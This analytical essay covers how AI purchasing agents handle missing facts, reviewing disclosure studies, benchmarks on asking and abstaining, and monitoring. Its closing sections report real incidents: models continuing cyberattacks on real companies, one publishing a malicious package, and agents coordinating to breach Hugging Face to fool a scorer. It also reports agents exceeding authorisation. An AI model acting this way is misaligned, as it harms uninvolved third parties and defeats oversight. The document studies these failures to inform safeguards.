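The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, provides the best available count of what developers disclose voluntarily. It covers 30 widely used agents, of which 12 are chat applications with tools, 5 work mainly through a browser or a device's screen, and 13 are platforms for automating business tasks.

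The researchers tried to fill in 45 fields for each agent, covering subjects such as its developer, tools, level of autonomy, interaction with websites and safety testing. They used information public by December 31, 2025, and corresponded with the developers. Seven of the researchers annotated the agents, and at least one other annotator checked every entry. Each company had four weeks to correct its entries. About 23% of the companies replied in some form, but only 4 of 30 made substantive comments.

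The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, or about one in six. Safety information was missing much more often, from 135 of 240 fields. The share of safety fields with no information ranged from 44% for chat applications to 66% for business platforms, the type a purchasing agent most resembles. Disclosure also varied by developer. Anthropic's Claude Code had information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had it in only one.

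The index also recorded how agents identify themselves to the people and websites they deal with.

| What the researchers found | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| No clear statement about how the agent treats websites' access rules | 16 |
| Published, stable details that let a website recognise the agent | 7 |
| Browser details that imitate Chrome, and home or local network addresses | 6 |
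| A digital signature on each web request | 1 |

The exception in the last row is OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. A website can check the signature to confirm that a request came from that product, but a supplier couldn't learn from this alone which company wanted the laptops. By contrast, Browser Use advertises that its agent can get past bot-blocking systems and browse "like a human". Business platforms generally leave it to their customers to tell people they are dealing with an AI, so the laptop company may have to do this itself.

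Staufer and colleagues did not test how the agents behave, so the index shows what developers have published, not whether their agents are safe. They use "None found" when they found no public information and "None" when they confirmed that something was absent. A developer marked "None found" for safety tests may have run tests and kept the results secret, or may never have run any. The laptop company would need to know which, because it can ask for existing results but would have to pay for tests that nobody has done.

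The index also describes products rather than the deployments on which duties depend. If customers build their own agents on a platform, the index assesses the most capable version they could easily set up. An entry might therefore mention a web browser that the laptop company has switched off, and no entry could include the company's $50,000 approval limit.

The researchers left out agents that companies use only internally and agents for a single field, such as legal analysis. They relied on documents in English and Mandarin, so they may have missed disclosures in other languages. A vendor may also tell paying customers things that it doesn't publish. The findings are good evidence that voluntary public reporting leaves large gaps, but a customer with enough bargaining power might be able to fill some of them.

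### Facts that nobody records

An agent's tools and permissions can change while it is working, so even an accurate description can become outdated. The agent may also create sub-agents to do part of its task. It could call copies of itself or program a new agent, as Chan and colleagues describe. Suppose the purchasing agent starts three copies to compare suppliers, and one of them accepts a quotation. The record lists only one agent, and a manager who stops that agent might leave the copies running.

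The vendor is in the best position to fix this. It could require every new sub-agent to start through a single program that gives it a name, limits its permissions and records both. This wouldn't cover a sub-agent that the purchasing agent set up through an account on an outside service, so the company would also have to restrict which services the purchasing agent can reach.

Users can also lose track of an agent that has no sub-agents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* counts 38 cases out of 695 in which users couldn't tell what an agent was doing, had done or was about to do. In half of these, which involved less autonomous systems, the user couldn't see one particular action or setting. For example, Meta's AI app put personal conversations in a public feed without its users fully realising. In other cases the agent was holding an instruction it had not yet carried out, as the purchasing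 agent might hold an order scheduled for Friday. The 38 may well be an undercount, because the collection includes only cases that somebody eventually noticed.

The problem is greatest when a person runs an agent on private hardware. Anyone with a suitable computer can download and run a model and agent software, with no vendor or central operator to keep a log. The agent software's code is public for 7 of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index. If the software calls a model over the internet, the model's provider still receives the requests. If the model is on the same computer, the only records may be the owner's and those of any websites or payment services that the agent contacted.

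Chan and colleagues suggest that compute providers, the companies that supply the hardware on which AI systems run, could help oversee large deployments that have no central operator. This might work for a thousand agents in a rented data centre, but not for a single agent on someone's home computer. The owner could keep a log, but an owner who is using the agent to send fraudulent invoices has a strong reason not to.

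### What deployers know about their own agents

Companies that deploy agents could record many of these facts themselves, but recent surveys suggest that many don't know which agents they have. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. It found that 68% reported high confidence in their view of their organisation's AI agents, yet 82% had discovered an agent they hadn't known about in the past year, so at least half gave both answers. The two answers can be consistent, because a company that has just searched for stray agents has some reason to feel confident. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, so some old ones probably still have working credentials.

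The press release says that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents in their systems, but the survey measured how many had found an agent they hadn't known about. Nobody can count the agents a company hasn't found. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

Other surveys had similar results. In a separate Cloud Security Alliance survey for the vendor Strata, 21% of organisations kept a real-time registry of their agents and another 32% had records that weren't updated in real time. SecureWorld's *Shadow AI's Next Act* cites a May 2026 survey by Pathlock, another security vendor, in which 51% of organisations weren't confident that they knew all the agents in their systems.

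Even a company that knows about an agent may be unable to tell what it did. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* reports on a survey, commissioned by the vendor Aembit, which found that more than two-thirds of organisations can't clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. This is partly because, as Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports, 43% of organisations use shared or generic accounts for agents, and 31% let agents act under a human user's identity. If the purchasing agent logs in as the finance manager, the log will list her as the sender of the $60,000.

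Security vendors paid for all of these surveys and would profit from alarming results, so the exact percentages deserve some scepticism. The deployer can easily fix the problem by giving each agent its own account, listing the agent with a named owner, and closing the account when the work is finished.

### Facts that nobody could have listed

Developers build agents before anyone knows exactly how people will use them. The purchasing agent's vendor may have written the agent's standing instructions a year before the laptop company became a customer. The company can add its own facts once it has chosen a use, but neither the company nor the vendor can list every situation the agent will meet.

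Economists and lawyers have studied the same problem in contracts. An ideal contract, which economists call a complete contingent contract, would specify what each party must do and would receive in every possible situation. Real contracts are incomplete, even when they look finished. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

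They argue that an AI system's objective is incomplete for similar reasons. In reinforcement learning, the designer specifies a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation, and the system learns to get a high score. The designer can score only the situations that the rule covers. The table applies their main reasons to the laptop contract.

| Why there is a gap | In the laptop contract | In an AI system's objective |
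|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the situation | Nothing about two accounts in the supplier's name | Designers didn't foresee a side effect |
| Covering it would cost too much | No separate rule for each possible fault in a laptop | Engineers decide not to code for rare cases |
| Nobody could verify it | Nothing about how hard the supplier must try to deliver early | No known method can train the system to do it |
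| The parties expect to know more later | Delivery time to be agreed after packing | Developers plan to revise the objective after release |
| Someone benefits from the gap | The supplier avoids mentioning low stock | Designers hide some information to improve training |

A fact is impossible to list only when no one has thought of it. The laptop company could fill some of the other gaps by spending more on lawyers or asking the supplier directly, but it may reasonably decide that this isn't worth the money.

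People can work under incomplete contracts because courts, customs and other people's reactions supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that has learned to move boxes across an empty room. Its reward function covers only boxes, so when someone later leaves a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human worker with an equally brief contract would walk around the vase, because she knows she isn't supposed to break things and could lose her job or feel ashamed if she did.

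They conclude that an AI system will need some way to consult the rules and norms around it. They don't think designers can just install a list of values, because whether the vase matters depends on the circumstances. The worker should perhaps break the vase to save time if the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, but perhaps not if those patients consider the vase sacred. So even an agent with excellent common sense would need to know what is in the boxes and who they are for.

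They also point out that a human worker has her own interests, while a designer chooses an AI system's goal, so in principle that goal should match the designer's interests. But when the stated goal differs from what the designer wanted, the system may act against those interests, much as a badly motivated employee would.

### Can an agent fill the gaps itself?

Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, including Hadfield, apply the argument to language models in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025). They note that developers train these models on human judgments about a limited set of examples, which can't cover every later use. For example, a model might recommend a bar to someone in a region that prohibits alcohol. They see these gaps partly as an opportunity, because the people affected can help decide how a model should behave.

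That is a good answer when the missing item is a value judgment. The company's staff and suppliers could usefully discuss whether a late payment is worse than a risky one. But the agent could not learn from their discussion which of two accounts is genuine unless someone had checked.

Agency law offers another way to fill gaps. A human agent normally has implied authority to do whatever her instructions reasonably require. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare this to getting an AI system to act well on an imperfectly specified goal. They add that computer scientists have given too little thought to third parties who deal with an agent. An instruction to buy laptops might imply permission to ask for quotations, but it is less clear what it implies about the supplier's interests.

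*Agent Contracts* (2026) uses incomplete contracts as an engineering method. The contracts fix the success criteria and resource limits but leave open how the agent does the work. If the agent exceeds its budget, for example, the system stops it automatically. This approach suits a request for 200 laptops at no more than $180,000, but it has the vase problem, because an agent could stay within budget and meet every listed criterion while breaking a rule that nobody thought to include.

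*Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) challenges the theory more directly. Legal scholars have generally assumed that when a contract doesn't address a point, the rest of its text reveals little about what the parties would have wanted. Arbel and Hoffman tested this by hiding a negotiated term in real contracts and asking readers to predict it. Ordinary people were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance, and experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time. Language models that saw only the rest of the contract were right 88% of the time. The models also did well when tested on more than 100 other contracts.

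The models did best when the hidden term was commercially normal. When the parties had chosen an unusual term, accuracy fell to about 60%, still higher than any group of people achieved. Arbel and Hoffman conclude that true gaps in contracts are rarer than scholars suppose.

This is strong evidence that a model can often work out an unwritten term. However, the parties had negotiated and written down every term hidden in the experiment, so the results may not carry over to situations that neither side imagined. Predicting a term is also different from finding out a fact. A model that reads the laptop contract might correctly infer that the supplier should confirm any new account number in writing, but it can't learn from the contract who sent Tuesday's email.

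Language models also do not reliably include contract terms that they are able to write. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, the agents left out contingencies they could easily have put into words, and their contracts were worth less than those of a simple rule-based negotiator. If the purchasing agent negotiates its own contracts, a person should check them for missing terms.

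Some gaps will remain, and someone has to decide what happens when the agent reaches one. In the economic work that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield review, the best party to decide is the one whose unwritten decisions affect the outcome more. For the deposit, that is probably the finance manager, who decides how carefully the company checks its suppliers.

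## Enforcing duties when some facts are unknown

At 9 a.m. on Wednesday, nobody at the company knows who sent Tuesday's email or whether the supplier really has a new account. The deposit is due today, so the purchasing agent has to decide what to do, and waiting is one of the options.

### Five choices

An agent that lacks a fact can investigate, ask a person, take a reversible step, refuse, or proceed on a stated assumption.

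| Choice | For the deposit | Why choose it | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out | Compare the new number with the account in the signed contract | It is cheap and takes up nobody's time | The source may be out of date |
| Ask a person | Have an employee phone the supplier on the number in the contract | A person can get facts that no system holds | The person may be slow, may not know, or may approve without reading |
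| Take a reversible step | Prepare the transfer as a draft for the manager to release | It saves time if the payment turns out to be right | She may release the draft in the belief that someone else checked it |
| Refuse | Leave the deposit unpaid and report why | It keeps the money from a thief | The company breaks its contract |
| Proceed on a stated assumption | Pay the account on file and report the assumption that it is still correct | It meets the deadline | Nobody may read the note until the money has gone |

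An agent that acts on an assumption has to make that assumption visible. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents behave on everyday tasks, separates agents that flag their assumptions from agents that treat unsupported information as established. Both kinds of agent might make the same payment, but only the agent that flags its assumption gives the manager something to check.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) distinguishes a request for permission from a request for a missing fact. "May I pay the deposit?" is a request for permission, and a manager can say yes without knowing which account is genuine. If the agent treats her answer as confirmation of the account, the company will have an approval on file even though nobody checked where the money was going.

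*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) calls the reversible option "write staging", which means holding a change as a draft until someone commits it. Cancelling Monday's order wouldn't count as reversible, because someone else might buy the laptops before the agent could reorder them.

They also distinguish two ways of bringing in a person. A checkpoint stops the agent at the same step every time, while escalation stops it only when it judges that it can't safely continue. In one of their examples, a public-sector organisation uses an agent to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. The original design had an expert approve every email. As the sorting became more accurate, the designers dropped this checkpoint and sent only low-confidence cases to an expert. That was reasonable because a department that receives the wrong document can send it back.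 The same change would be riskier for a $60,000 payment, because a thief who received the money wouldn't return it.

Too many approval requests can make approval worthless. An article in Stack Overflow's *Dispatches from O'Reilly* describes reviewers who stop reading and click "Approve" because the queue keeps growing. A manager who needs two minutes to read a request can handle 30 an hour. If 100 arrive each hour, she has 36 seconds for each.

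The article proposes sending people only the exceptions. An AI insurance agent with authority up to £10 million would handle a £2 million property itself and refer a £15 million one to a senior underwriter. The article also suggests limiting each agent to, say, three referrals an hour and suspending it if it needs more. This limits the reviewer's workload, but a fourth genuine problem within an hour would stop all of the agent's work. The article offers an engineer's argument for this design but no measurements of how well it works.

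### When asking is worth the cost

Suppose that asking about the account costs $150 in staff time and always reveals a wrong account, and that paying a wrong account loses the whole $60,000. If *p* is the chance that the account is wrong, paying without asking loses *p* × $60,000 on average. Asking is cheaper when

*p* × $60,000 > $150, or *p* > 0.25%.

| Chance that the account is wrong | Average loss without asking | Cost of asking | Cheaper choice |
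|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1,200 | $150 | Ask, which saves $1,050 |
| 0.25% | $150 | $150 | No difference |
| 0.1% | $60 | $150 | Pay, which saves $90 |

A new account number that arrived by email might well belong in the top row, and an account that has received the company's payments for years might well belong in the bottom row.

Real phone calls are less reliable. If a call exposes only 80% of wrong accounts, the threshold rises to 0.31%. If calls expose every wrong account but one in 20 delays the payment until Thursday, and a late payment costs $2,000, asking costs $100 more on average and the threshold is 0.42%.

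The answer to the question must also be able to change what the agent does. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes that an agent ask only when it expects the question to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve its next action. For the deposit, the goal is already clear, since the employee who typed the instruction wants 200 laptops. But she probably doesn't know the supplier's account number, so asking her would cost money and leave *p* unchanged.

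The harder problem is that nobody knows *p*. Suppose the company has made 500 payments like this one, all to the right account. If the true error rate were 0.6%, a run of 500 correct payments would still happen about 5% of the time. To rule out a rate of 0.25% by the same standard, the company would need about 1,200 correct payments in a row. Those payments would also have to be similar to this one, because a thousand transfers to unchanged accounts are poor evidence about a transfer to a changed one.

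Uncertainty about *p* is often a reason to ask. If the finance team is 90% sure that *p* is 0.1% but thinks it might be 2%, the average is 0.29%. Asking is then slightly cheaper, even though the team believes it is probably unnecessary.

The calculation also depends on whose losses it includes. Suppose insurance would cover all but the first $5,000. The company's threshold for asking would rise to 3%, so at a 2% chance of error it would save money by not asking. The average total loss would still be $1,200, but the insurer would bear most of it. Or suppose the supplier has turned away other buyers and would lose $30,000 if the deposit went astray. At a 0.2% chance of error, the company's average loss is $120, which doesn't justify a $150 call. Including the supplier's average loss of $60 raises the total to $180, which is enough to justify the call.

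A deployer that does this calculation for itself can therefore reach the wrong answer even if its arithmetic is correct, which is one reason to write a fixed rule instead. The finance manual already requires a phone call before any payment to a changed account, and the agent should follow that rule without redoing the calculation. The calculation is for writing such rules and for deciding cases that no rule covers.

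### Turning a duty into a rule

A person can follow the instruction "pay the deposit on time, but be careful if the account has changed." For a program to enforce it, someone has to specify a condition on the context, the action that condition permits, a check before the action, and a default for when the program can't evaluate the condition.

| Part of the rule | For the deposit |
|---|---|
| Condition | The contract makes the deposit due, the account matches the one on file, and no reported change is waiting for a phone call |
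| Permitted action | One transfer of up to $60,000 to that account, with a manager's approval code |
| Check before the action | The payment tool reads the contract date, the account on file, the list of reported changes and the approval code immediately before sending |
| Default | If any of these is missing or unreadable, hold the transfer as a draft and alert the finance manager |

On Wednesday morning this rule blocks the payment, because Tuesday's email is on the list as a reported change that nobody has confirmed. Once an employee phones the supplier and learns that the email was fake, she clears the entry and the agent can pay the account on file. The rule can block the payment only if a person or program has added the email to the list.

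A condition can be true, false or unknown, and carelessly written software treats unknown as true. If the list of reported changes fails to load, a program that searches it will find no changes, the same result it would get if the supplier's account hadn't changed. The payment tool should therefore check that the list has loaded before searching it.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that the final verdict on whether an agent may act should be yes or no, and that the same estimate of the situation should always produce the same verdict. This makes the decision easier to audit. When the verdict is no, their system restricts the plan or hands control to a person. The uncertainty moves to the earlier step that estimates the situation. For example, if a blurred digit in the account number on a scanned invoice could be a 3 or an 8, someone still has to decide how sure the software must be before it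 counts the account as a match.

In the design that Stack Overflow published, the agent has no credentials for changing anything. It submits a structured proposal, and a separate program compares the proposal with limits that the agent can't edit. The agent also reports its confidence, and in the sample settings a case goes to a person if that confidence is below 65%. High confidence is never grounds for approval, because language models judge their own uncertainty badly.

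The same design also handles facts that change between the check and the action. Suppose the manager approves the deposit at 11:00, based on what the agent found at 10:45, and someone changes the account on file at 11:05. The program checks the facts again just before paying and rejects the approval if they have changed too much. These extra checks slow down every payment, and the company has to keep its rules up to date. According to the article, the controls are worthwhile only where a wrong action would cost far more than they do.

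Some duties don't fit this form. For example, no database field shows whether a seller is too confused to bargain. The company could write a narrower rule, such as stopping if the seller mentions being in hospital, but this would miss many vulnerable sellers and interrupt some capable ones.

### What agents do when context is missing

A vendor's configuration may leave out rules that exist elsewhere in the customer's organisation. For example, the purchasing agent's standing instructions might not mention the finance rule about changed accounts. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 35 invented agents, each with a company policy, a role description and a configuration that may omit constraints the policies impose. Each of the 887 test cases is a legitimate request, an innocent request outside the agent's job, a deliberate attempt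 to misuse the agent, or an attack.

The researchers had a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, sort the cases into these four classes. They scored it by macro-F1, an average across the classes that falls when the model misses cases or raises false alarms.

| What the model received with each case | Score on all four classes | Score on innocent requests outside the agent's job |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the agent | 43% | 2% |
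| The full policies, role and configuration | 45% | 8% |
| A structured profile extracted from those documents | 79% | 76% |

The profile listed the agent's purpose, permitted tasks, tools, data and prohibitions. Where the documents conflicted, company policy took priority over the role, and the role over the configuration, so a gap in a vendor's settings couldn't override a finance rule. The profile came from the same documents, so organising the facts mattered much more than supplying them, which is encouraging for anyone who keeps a context record.

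The experiment tested a model that classifies requests, not agents at work. The scores combine complete and incomplete configurations, so they don't isolate the effect of omitting a rule. The model that extracted the profiles had also checked the benchmark's labels, which could have inflated the result.

Agents do badly when they have to get the facts themselves. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four frontier models 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses, and withheld some of the facts. The models' initial plans were unworkable on 58–98% of the tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts from the start. The models could ask questions, but they uncovered only 39–52% of the facts that would change the best plan. They also uncovered 32–41% of similarly worded facts that made no difference, so their questions were only slightly better than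 indiscriminate ones.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) found a similar problem in computer-use agents working for simulated users. On information tasks, where users most often left out requirements, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. Across all models, 24% of the 609 questions were about something the user had omitted, and 53% were about something the user had already stated.

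Sometimes the agent should stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. The agent should complete one task in each pair and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. Agents scored only if they got both right, and the best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. Difficulty varied greatly by type of problem.

| Problem | Equivalent in the laptop purchase | Average score | Best model's score |
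|---|---|---|---|
| The agent lacks a necessary tool | No payment tool | 67% | 97% |
| The instruction lacks a necessary detail | No delivery address | 51% | 69% |
| The instruction is ambiguous | Two open orders with the same supplier | 39% | 53% |
| The evidence conflicts | The email and the contract give different accounts | 28% | 40% |

The purchasing agent's problem on Wednesday is the hardest type, one that comes to light only during the work. In 74% of the failures on such problems, the agent went ahead after a tool had returned the relevant information. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. These models date from before mid-2026, and newer ones may do better.

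*ACCORD* (2026) also suggests that missing facts explain only some failures, so a company that supplies every fact will still see some mistakes. A GPT-5-mini agent had acted without getting the information it needed in 8 of 30 sampled failures on simulated household tasks and in 11 of 30 on tasks involving everyday apps.

An agent may also have the facts and still exceed its authority. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) based 286 tasks on 44 real cases. In one scenario, a user asks for suggestions about which emails to delete, and the agent deletes some. Across 6,864 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, agents exceeded their authorisation 19.2% of the time. More reasoning made almost no difference. On matched tasks, agents exceeded their authorisation more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious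 instructions (17.6%), so a filter for attacks would leave much of the problem unsolved. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) likewise reports that coding agents cross boundaries when harmless instructions about running software are too vague.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the subject area and other factors. But the agents chose when to ask, so asking may not have caused the better behaviour. The simulated user was also always available and never got tired of questions, unlike a busy finance manager.

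Questioning a model about what it would do is a poor way to predict whether it will ask when carrying out a task. Pochampally had ten models judge proposed actions in 48 scenarios, then carry out the same scenarios as tasks with simulated tools. Every model asked less often when acting, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but a company should test its purchasing agent with a dummy payment tool rather than a questionnaire.

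The wording of the question mattered too. A reply of "yes" led an agent to act in 117 of 120 cases when it had simply asked for permission, but in only a third of cases when it had asked about timing.

One answer is to give agents the rules in advance. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) tested eight agents on tasks that depended on a user's standing rules. Supplying the missing rules raised accuracy by 62.1 to 76.6 percentage points, but the agents seldom obtained those rules by asking, even when forced to ask questions.

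### Instructions, access limits and monitoring

A company can enforce a duty by telling the agent about it, limiting what the agent can reach, or monitoring the agent as it works. Who needs to know the facts depends on the method.

| Method | Facts it needs | Who must have them | What happens if one is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | The rule and the facts that trigger it | The agent, when it acts | The agent may guess |
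| Access limit | The tools, accounts and amounts the task requires | Whoever sets the permissions, before the agent acts | The limit may block a good payment or allow a bad one |
| Real-time monitoring | What the agent is doing and what it may do in this deployment | Whoever runs the monitor, in time to intervene | The monitor may miss a breach or raise a false alarm |

Explicit written instructions work better than the experiments above might suggest. When Pochampally gave three models written policies that settled each case, the models decided correctly 97.3–100% of the time, and their only errors were unnecessary questions. The cases were short and synthetic, so a long purchase with dozens of emails could be harder. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that when the prompt states an agent's limits, a test measures whether the agent can match text rather than whether it can infer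 those limits. Deployers therefore have a good reason to write the limits down, even though doing so is a flaw in a study of inference.

Access limits don't depend on the agent's cooperation. The payment tool's $50,000 limit is an example of what Safin and Balta call tool fencing. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer that they should have refused, and only the low balance in the simulated account stopped them. A deliberate limit would have been a better safeguard.

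Someone has to set the limit before knowing exactly what the task requires. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) tests a system that derives permissions from the user's task and blocks anything else. An instruction such as "pay whatever the latest invoice asks for" doesn't specify an amount or an account. The paper recommends that the agent look up such details first, so that the system doesn't have to interrupt the user for authorisation later. This determines which payment the agent may make, but not whether the invoice is genuine, so if a thief wrote the invoice, the system will permit a payment to the thief's account.

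Monitoring can cover duties that are hard to express as a limit, but the monitor also needs context. Copty and colleagues tested monitors on more than 10,000 runs by agents in simulated workplaces. Most of the runs contained hidden malicious instructions. They measured how often each monitor gave a higher score to a run with a successful attack than to a run without one, where chance would be 50%. A monitor that received only the record of the run did so 84.3% of the time. Adding the agent's configuration raised this to 89.7%, and a structured profile raised it to 94.9%.

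False alarms are the main drawback. At a fixed threshold, the monitor with the profile caught 93.3% of successful attacks, but about a quarter of its alarms were false. Another monitor, AlignmentCheck, caught slightly fewer (91.2%), with only about 4% false alarms.

Attacks succeeded in nearly a quarter of the runs, far more often than would be expected in a real purchasing department. The published figures imply that the monitor with the profile flagged about 9% of runs in which no attack succeeded. If only one run in 1,000 went wrong, that rate would produce nearly 100 false alarms for every real one, and reviewers would soon stop reading them. The false-alarm rate might be lower in practice, because most of the harmless runs in the experiment were failed attacks rather than ordinary work.

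These monitors also read the records of finished runs, which is too late to stop a bank transfer. To protect the deposit, a monitor would have to receive the proposed payment and hold it until someone decided whether to allow it. It would also need the agent's actions, which the vendor may have, and the company's finance rules. Either the company runs the monitor itself or it and the vendor have to share information.

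For the deposit, restricting payments to the account on file is simpler than monitoring because it requires only one fact, which the company already has. Monitoring is more useful for problems that no single field would reveal, such as an agent starting to order docking stations that nobody requested.

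## Cases in which agents acted on wrong or missing facts

Suppose the vendor has told the purchasing agent that its payment tool is a dummy, but the tool is live. The agent tests the tool by transferring $60,000 to the account in Tuesday's email, and the money goes to the thief. If the agent would have held the payment had it known the tool was live, the wrong information explains the loss, and correcting it should prevent a similar one.

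The agent might instead know that the tool is live and that nobody has phoned the supplier, but pay anyway because paying completes its task. A better context record wouldn't help, because the agent's information is already accurate, so the company needs a limit that the agent can't override.

Between April and July 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests at Anthropic, OpenAI and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body. All three have published accounts that give some idea of which kind of failure occurred.

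### Anthropic's three incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) concerns capture-the-flag tests. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. The prompt described Claude's environment as a simulation with no internet access and didn't limit where Claude could look for the flag.

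In fact, the machines were connected to the internet, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that provided the test environments. Neither company noticed until late July, when OpenAI's disclosure of a similar incident prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six, across three incidents, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

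Designers of these tests often include realistic details, so a target's realistic appearance was only weak evidence that it was real. Each model eventually encountered stronger evidence.

| Model | What it attacked | Evidence that this was real | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A company whose web address matched the fictional target's name | It recognised in its written reasoning that the company's system was real | Continued the attack in all four runs |
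| Claude Mythos 5, in one run | Any computer that installed a malicious software package it had published | It had to register accounts with outside services, and strangers' computers began installing the package | Decided that it was still in a simulation |
| An internal research model, in one run | A company it found after scanning about 9,000 targets | The machine it had broken into belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the challenge | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

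Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage, taking login credentials and gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data.

Mythos 5 found a document telling the fictional company's staff to install a package that didn't exist, so it published one under that name on PyPI, a public software registry. It needed an email address to open an account there, and it tried to obtain money for a phone number before finding an email provider that didn't require one. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Mythos 5 used credentials from the scanner to get further into the security company's systems.

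Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because it didn't recognise the genuine certificates that secured its connections and partly because the computers correctly gave the year as 2026.

The false statement in the prompt explains why all three models started their attacks, but not everything they did afterwards. It best explains the research model's behaviour, because that model stopped once it realised the truth, though Anthropic would have liked it to stop sooner. Mythos 5 had good reason to stop even if it was unsure whether it was in a simulation, because stopping in a simulation would have meant losing a test result, while continuing on the real internet could harm strangers. Anthropic considers how far Mythos 5 went less than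 ideal, whatever the model believed about its environment.

Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, so a false belief about this can't explain the last part of its attack. Anthropic says that models that carried on in this way assumed the real system was part of the challenge. However, it mentions such reasoning in only two of the four runs it describes, which leaves the other two unexplained.

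Anthropic and Irregular could both have corrected the error. Anthropic says both should have checked every route to the internet before the tests, monitored the logs during them and reviewed the records more thoroughly afterwards. It also thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. A context record would have listed "no internet access" as an entry without evidence, and trying to open an outside website from one of the test machines might have exposed the mistake within seconds. The victims were less able to help. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by July 30, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

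Anthropic wrote that many factors had contributed but that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It thereby accepted forward responsibility for preventing a repeat, but the statement doesn't settle how Anthropic and Irregular would divide the cost of any harm. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion. It was arranging for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to review the transcripts.

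### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a target program using one specified flaw. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions made clear that the agents should use only that flaw and would fail if they used another method. OpenAI also meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

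Nobody had told the agents that some tasks had no solution. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its version. The agents worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

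Instead, the agents tried to find out how to fool the scorer. About 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board on a server that OpenAI used to supply them with software. Between July 11 and July 13, about 700 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, partly to find clues about the scorer. They exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems and used login credentials that other people had exposed online. They gained control of parts of the company's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

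One of these agents' false beliefs helps explain why they attacked Hugging Face, but it didn't lead them to think they were allowed to. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was "outside intended scope" but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task.

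A few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it had no right to use. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried to.

The agents' own reasoning contradicts a July report in Fortune (2026) that they may not have considered their work cheating. OpenAI has since described their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

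The two August investigations differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks, whereas METR concludes that information about the scorer mattered more. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, so most had both motives, neither of which would have made the attack authorised.

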